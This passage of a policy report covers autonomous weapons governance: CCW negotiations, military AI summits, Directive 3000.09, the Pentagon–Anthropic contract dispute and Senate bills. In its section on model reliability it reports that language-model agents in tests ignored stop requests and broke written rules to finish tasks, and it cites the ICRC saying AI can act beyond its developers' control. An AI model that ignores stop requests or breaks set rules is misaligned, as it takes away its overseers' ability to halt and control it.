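The group will consider how existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, what would help states follow it, and whether they need to codify the law or develop it further. It will also recommend whether the CCW's parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. It will first meet from March 1 to 5, 2027, and again from August 30 to September 3.

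The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The new mandate is a small step forward, because it requires the group to write the instrument, while the 2023 mandate required it to formulate only "elements of an instrument".

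Losing "negotiate" matters less than one might expect from the night's argument, because consensus would have applied either way. Russia could have accepted the word and still refused the treaty in 2028. Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more. Had those words stayed in the mandate, any state that wanted a text without bans would have had to explain how it met the terms. Now the group could finish on time with a document that restates existing law and contains no bans.

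### A summit in Spain and a meeting in Shenzhen

Governments have also sought softer commitments through a series of summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands started in 2023. The summits aim at shared principles for all military uses of AI, not just weapons. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that only 35 of the 85 countries there signed its declaration, *Pathways to Action*. More than 60 had backed the previous summit's text in 2024, including the United States, which did not sign this time. China, which had endorsed the 2023 text, did not sign either.

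Hiebert also counts Russia among the countries that refused, but Just Security notes that the organisers had excluded Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. The declaration's principles included human responsibility throughout a system's life and a ban on AI authorising a nuclear strike. Signing created no legal duties, so fear of being bound does not easily explain the drop in support. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* suggests that the American and Chinese refusals made other countries hesitate too. Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027.

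Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

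China's written phrase is about AI in general and doesn't mention weapons. Bessent's version concerns military decisions, but "involved" could mean that a person approves each target or that a person once switched the system on. Two years earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in their written summaries. That commitment was narrower, but each side could later hold the other to its wording.

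### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The law requires commanders to take precautions to spare civilians, but it does not specify whether a drone may search a valley for twenty minutes or for two and a half hours. Austria warned in September that without common rules, states would end up with "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Until recently, diplomats dealt mostly with weapons that make mistakes, but in its statement after the November conference, the ICRC added another reason for a treaty, arguing that AI has been shown to be capable of acting outside the control of the people who develop and use it.

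A treaty can also affect states that never join it. If enough countries refuse to buy or host a type of weapon, manufacturers lose customers and armies that use it face political consequences. Supporters can therefore think a treaty is worth having even if they don't expect Russia to comply.

The measures that the experts agreed in September call for suitable limits on time and area but give no figures. A binding protocol with the same wording would clearly require armies to set limits but let each army choose its own. To get the legal clarity they want, treaty supporters would have to secure numerical limits, or at least specific bans.

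### The case that existing law is enough

Russia told the September meeting that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons with AI. It accepts that human control helps armies follow the law, but says each state should decide what form that control takes. It also sees advantages in these weapons that could reduce harm. In a working paper dated November 4, the United States said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions, properly used, can lower the risk to civilians. It argued that a non-binding document would be easier to update as technology changes, and that states could apply it at once instead of waiting for ratification.

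This is partly correct. Existing law already forbids attacking civilians and using weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target, so an army that launched a weapon that met China's five-trait definition would break it. The argument about updating is also reasonable, because drone software changes so much in a year.

But a rule that applies in principle may have little effect if nobody can check whether an army followed it, as with the drones near Bakhmut. A specific rule, such as one requiring armies to keep records of each attack, would give investigators something to look for. A non-binding document could also recommend such records, but an army would risk little by ignoring it. At a UN debate in May 2023, a Russian diplomat acknowledged that many delegations put human control first but said that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different".

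### The fear of binding only oneself

Other governments like the idea of limits but fear that their enemies would ignore them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma", after a problem in game theory. Suppose each of two rivals scores 3 points if both hold back, 1 if both deploy the weapons, 4 if it alone deploys them and 0 if only its rival does. Each side scores one point more by deploying, whatever its rival does, so both deploy and score 1 when they would have scored 3 if both had held back.

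Inspections could change the result. If a state loses 2 points when inspectors catch it cheating, cheating on a rival that complies earns an average of 4 − 2*q* points, where *q* is the chance of being caught. Complying is better only if *q* is more than one half. Inspectors would struggle to catch cheating that often, because a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may differ only in their software settings.

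The dilemma also depends on the weapon helping its owner. Suppose an unpredictable weapon lowers its owner's payoff by 2 points because it attacks the owner's troops or starts a wider war. Against a restrained rival, deploying it then earns 2, while holding back earns 3. Against a rival that deploys, the payoffs are −1 and 0. Each side does better by holding back, with or without a treaty. By this reasoning, a ban on unpredictable weapons should be the easiest to accept, since a careful army would give up little. It would give up much more under a ban on predictable weapons that hunt soldiers.

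Japan told the UN in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement. It also said it preferred "effective rules" to binding ones and wanted every state with advanced technology to take part. A protocol binds only the states that join it, so if Japan joined one and China, Russia and North Korea did not, the protocol's limits would apply to Japan alone among the four.

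Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines went outside the CCW, which requires consensus, and signed their own treaty in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. The treaty greatly reduced the trade in mines, but several European countries have recently withdrawn from it because of the threat from Russia, which never joined.

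## United States policy and the dispute with AI suppliers

Without a treaty, the main limits on American autonomous weapons are the Pentagon's own rules, especially Directive 3000.09. The directive allows weapons that select their own targets, but senior officials must usually approve the weapons first. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic insisted on a stricter limit in its contract with the Pentagon. The government stopped using its products and labelled the company a risk to national security.

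### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its central rule is that weapons must be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision kept that wording, and an official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

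Much of the directive is about procedure. Suppose a company offers the Pentagon the drone that hunts radars in the valley. Before formal development begins, three officials have to approve it: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, limits attacks in time and area, and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

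The drone goes through a second review before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. By then, testers must have tried the drone in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. They must also have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. If engineers later retrain it to attack trucks as well as radars, it will probably have to go through both reviews again.

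Some weapons are exempt from these reviews, including semi-autonomous ones and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for any weapon if the military need is urgent.

The directive requires the U.S. Department of Defense to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The department defines "minimise" as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and notes that a weapon could otherwise reach the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything. This definition is sensible, but the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level.

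### What it does not require

The directive explicitly covers weapons that attack without further input from an operator, and it sets out how to get them approved. It does not require a person in the loop, though many people believe it does. A commander who chooses the valley, the hour and the type of radar may have exercised enough judgment to launch a drone that nobody monitors.

Human Rights Watch (2023) argued that the revision missed a chance to clarify ambiguities in the 2012 text. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the extra procedure might sound daunting but was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light". Both can be right, because a clear route to approval makes autonomous weapons easier to build while making it harder to avoid review.

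Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say whether they had approved any autonomous weapon. The directive also binds only the Defense Department. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to the police.

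### What the January 2026 memo changed

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a six-page AI strategy for the Pentagon, which uses "Department of War" as a secondary title. Two months later, Human Rights Watch wrote that the strategy had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment.

The public text of the memo (Department of War, 2026) does not support this. In it, Hegseth neither mentions nor cancels Directive 3000.09 or the requirement for human judgment. Later documents also treat the directive as still in force. In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it, and in the summer Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, described the human-judgment requirement as existing Pentagon policy. However, the memo has a classified annex, so the public text can't settle the matter completely.

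Human Rights Watch had reason to worry, however, because the memo could weaken the directive without repealing it. Hegseth told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by statute. The directive is department policy, so under a literal reading of the memo the board could waive parts of it, including the human-judgment rule, which the older waiver for urgent need does not cover. The same under secretary is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

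Hegseth also ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that use AI to follow the department's separate Responsible AI strategy. Officials could therefore change what the directive requires by rewriting that strategy, without amending the directive itself.

In the memo, Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One of his seven leading projects would develop AI agents to manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Such agents may fall outside the directive because they are not weapons themselves. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system.

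The order that mattered most to AI companies gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepted this language could no longer forbid a military use that the law allows.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's existing contract with the Pentagon ruled out using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Liang, the company rejected changes that would have removed these safeguards.

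Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in late February that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models weren't reliable enough to run them. The company did not argue that such weapons were wrong in principle. The department replied that the government, not a supplier, decides how the military may lawfully use what it buys.

The directive permits a weapon that Anthropic's terms ruled out. If the three officials approved a drone that used Claude to choose its own targets, the department would comply with its own policy but break its contract with Anthropic.

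On February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors, suppliers and partners from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026) reports that the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

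The Pentagon quickly signed an agreement with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which accepted the condition of "any lawful use". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included the principle that humans are responsible for the use of force, and that the department already reflected this principle in law and policy. But a person can be responsible for an attack without having approved its target. If the agreement relies on existing policy to limit autonomous weapons, the department can loosen that limit by rewriting the policy.

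In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year. The deadline was September 3, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new version.

The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable a military AI system, prevent its use or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Military AI must also be "controllable", which Trump defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. So the memorandum keeps human control as an aim but makes it harder for suppliers to enforce it.

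### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the government's measures in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin, in northern California, ruled in its favour. She found that the designation was not based on a credible threat and was retaliation for the company's public criticism during contract negotiations (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). Her order permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

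In early September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote on X that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. He was responding to remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, saw a division within the administration.

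Anthropic's other, narrower case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the supply-chain label on September 25. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the designation, with one judge dissenting, and that Anthropic was considering its options. The two sides had not settled by then.

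The September ruling came in a separate case rather than on appeal from Lin's, so it did not simply overturn her decision. The cases were about how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms. Neither ruling seems to have depended on whether Claude could safely run a weapon.

### Are the models reliable enough?

The public evidence favours Anthropic on this point. In tests, language-model agents have sometimes ignored stop requests or broken written rules to finish a task. The tests covered office and coding agents, not weapons, but the lack of a comparable weapons test is a reason not to assume that a weapon run by such a model would be safe.

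The department can reply that reliability depends on the job. A model that is too unreliable to hunt trucks near a town might be good enough to aim a ship's guns at incoming missiles over an empty sea, when the ship would otherwise be hit. A blanket ban in a contract rules out both uses. The military also knows things a supplier usually doesn't, such as the enemy's tactics, the limits on the mission and the results of classified tests. Under the directive, a weapon that fails its tests should not enter service, whatever the contract allows.

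This reply depends on the tests being thorough, and the department has made that harder to believe. Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the staff of the independent testing office, and in his January memo he called for the newest AI models to be in use within 30 days of public release. If testers ran 20 trials a day for those 30 days and saw no failures, they could show only that the failure rate was probably below 0.5%. The memo does not apply the 30-day target to weapons specifically, and officials could allow more time for them. But the department is asking people to trust its tests while treating testing as a possible obstacle.

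### Who should decide?

The government's case does not depend on the models being reliable. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money for a weapon, and courts can try an officer for an unlawful attack, but none of them can do much about a company's usage policy. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work in the middle of a war. If suppliers could each forbid particular missions, the military would have to plan around the moral views of several companies, and those views might change with a new chief executive. A company that refuses to support an autonomous weapon could later refuse to help defend an ally.

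Anthropic's side can answer that refusing to sell a product is different from governing its use. A manufacturer that knows its brakes fail at high speed may refuse to supply them for racing cars, even if racing is legal and the buyer accepts the risk. The developer also knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do. The refusal did not leave the military without AI, since the Pentagon could buy from another supplier and did so within days.

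Both arguments are good, but they concern different powers. The government has a strong case against a supplier that could switch off a system during a battle, the danger Trump's memorandum describes, but a weaker one for punishing a company that declines a contract in advance. Lin's ruling similarly allowed the Pentagon to choose another supplier but blocked the wider measures. The appeals court's decision shows that judges can disagree about how much the government may do in the name of national security.

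### What a supplier's limits can prevent

Even if Anthropic was right about its models, its contract was a weak safeguard. It bound the Pentagon only when the Pentagon used Claude, and another supplier accepted the terms that Anthropic refused. A company may not be able to see what its model does on a classified network, so it might never learn that a customer had broken the agreement. A supplier under financial pressure could also drop the limit without asking anyone.

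One advantage of the contract over the directive was that the Pentagon could not change it alone. The Pentagon writes, interprets and waives its own policy, mostly in private. Anthropic's refusal made the disagreement public, and members of Congress introduced several bills over the following months.

Suppliers have a harder time stopping hostile users. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Russian developers had used AI to build software for attack drones. A company that runs a model on its own computers can look for requests for such software and close the accounts behind them. But it can't recall code the developers have already copied, and the finished drone may not need a language model. The developers could also switch to a model that anyone can download and run privately.

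Supporters of the Pentagon can cite the report as evidence that supplier limits restrain the United States more than its enemies. But it doesn't show that the limits are useless, because closing an account can slow a project down, and a supplier that watches for misuse may learn what an enemy is building. Such a report covers only the cases a company has detected, so it gives little indication of how many developers were never caught. It also has no bearing on whether current models are reliable enough to choose targets, since Russia having an unreliable weapon doesn't make that kind of weapon safer.

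### Bills in Congress

A law could avoid some weaknesses of both a contract and a directive. It would apply no matter which company supplied the model, and the Pentagon could not waive it unless Congress allowed it to.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill on June 10, 2026. Liang reports that its rules on autonomous weapons largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into law. It would also require weapons to let operators supervise them, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to record how each weapon selected its targets and keep a database of failures and near misses. The draft would also bar AI from ever deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

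The table compares the draft with the other two safeguards.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Anthropic's contract terms | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that select their own targets | Allowed, usually after senior review | Not with Anthropic's models | Allowed, with human supervision and a way to intervene |
| Whom the rule binds | Defense Department | The department when it uses Claude | Defense Department |
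| Who can loosen it | Defense Department | Anthropic and the department together | Congress |

The requirement to supervise and intervene would change policy more than the phrase about judgment. Read literally, it would rule out the radar-hunting drone with no radio link, because nobody could supervise it or end its attack after launch. Yet the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Pentagon lawyers would probably argue that a timer or a boundary set before launch is enough. Congress could avoid that argument by stating whether the operator must be able to communicate with the weapon in flight.

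The draft still does not explain what human judgment would look like in practice, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The draft would give more work to the independent testing office, although the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would ban the use of AI to select targets for nuclear weapons, a provision the committee left out. Senator Gallego has pressed the Pentagon for answers rather than new law, asking in his letter to Hegseth how the department will stop enemies from manipulating autonomous weapons to kill friendly troops or civilians. A rule requiring human judgment does not directly address that danger.

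The House Armed Services Committee approved a much looser version on June 5. It tells the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves most of the details to the department. Liang was unsure whether the Senate rules would pass the full Congress. If the House version prevailed, the Pentagon could still rewrite the rules for its own weapons.
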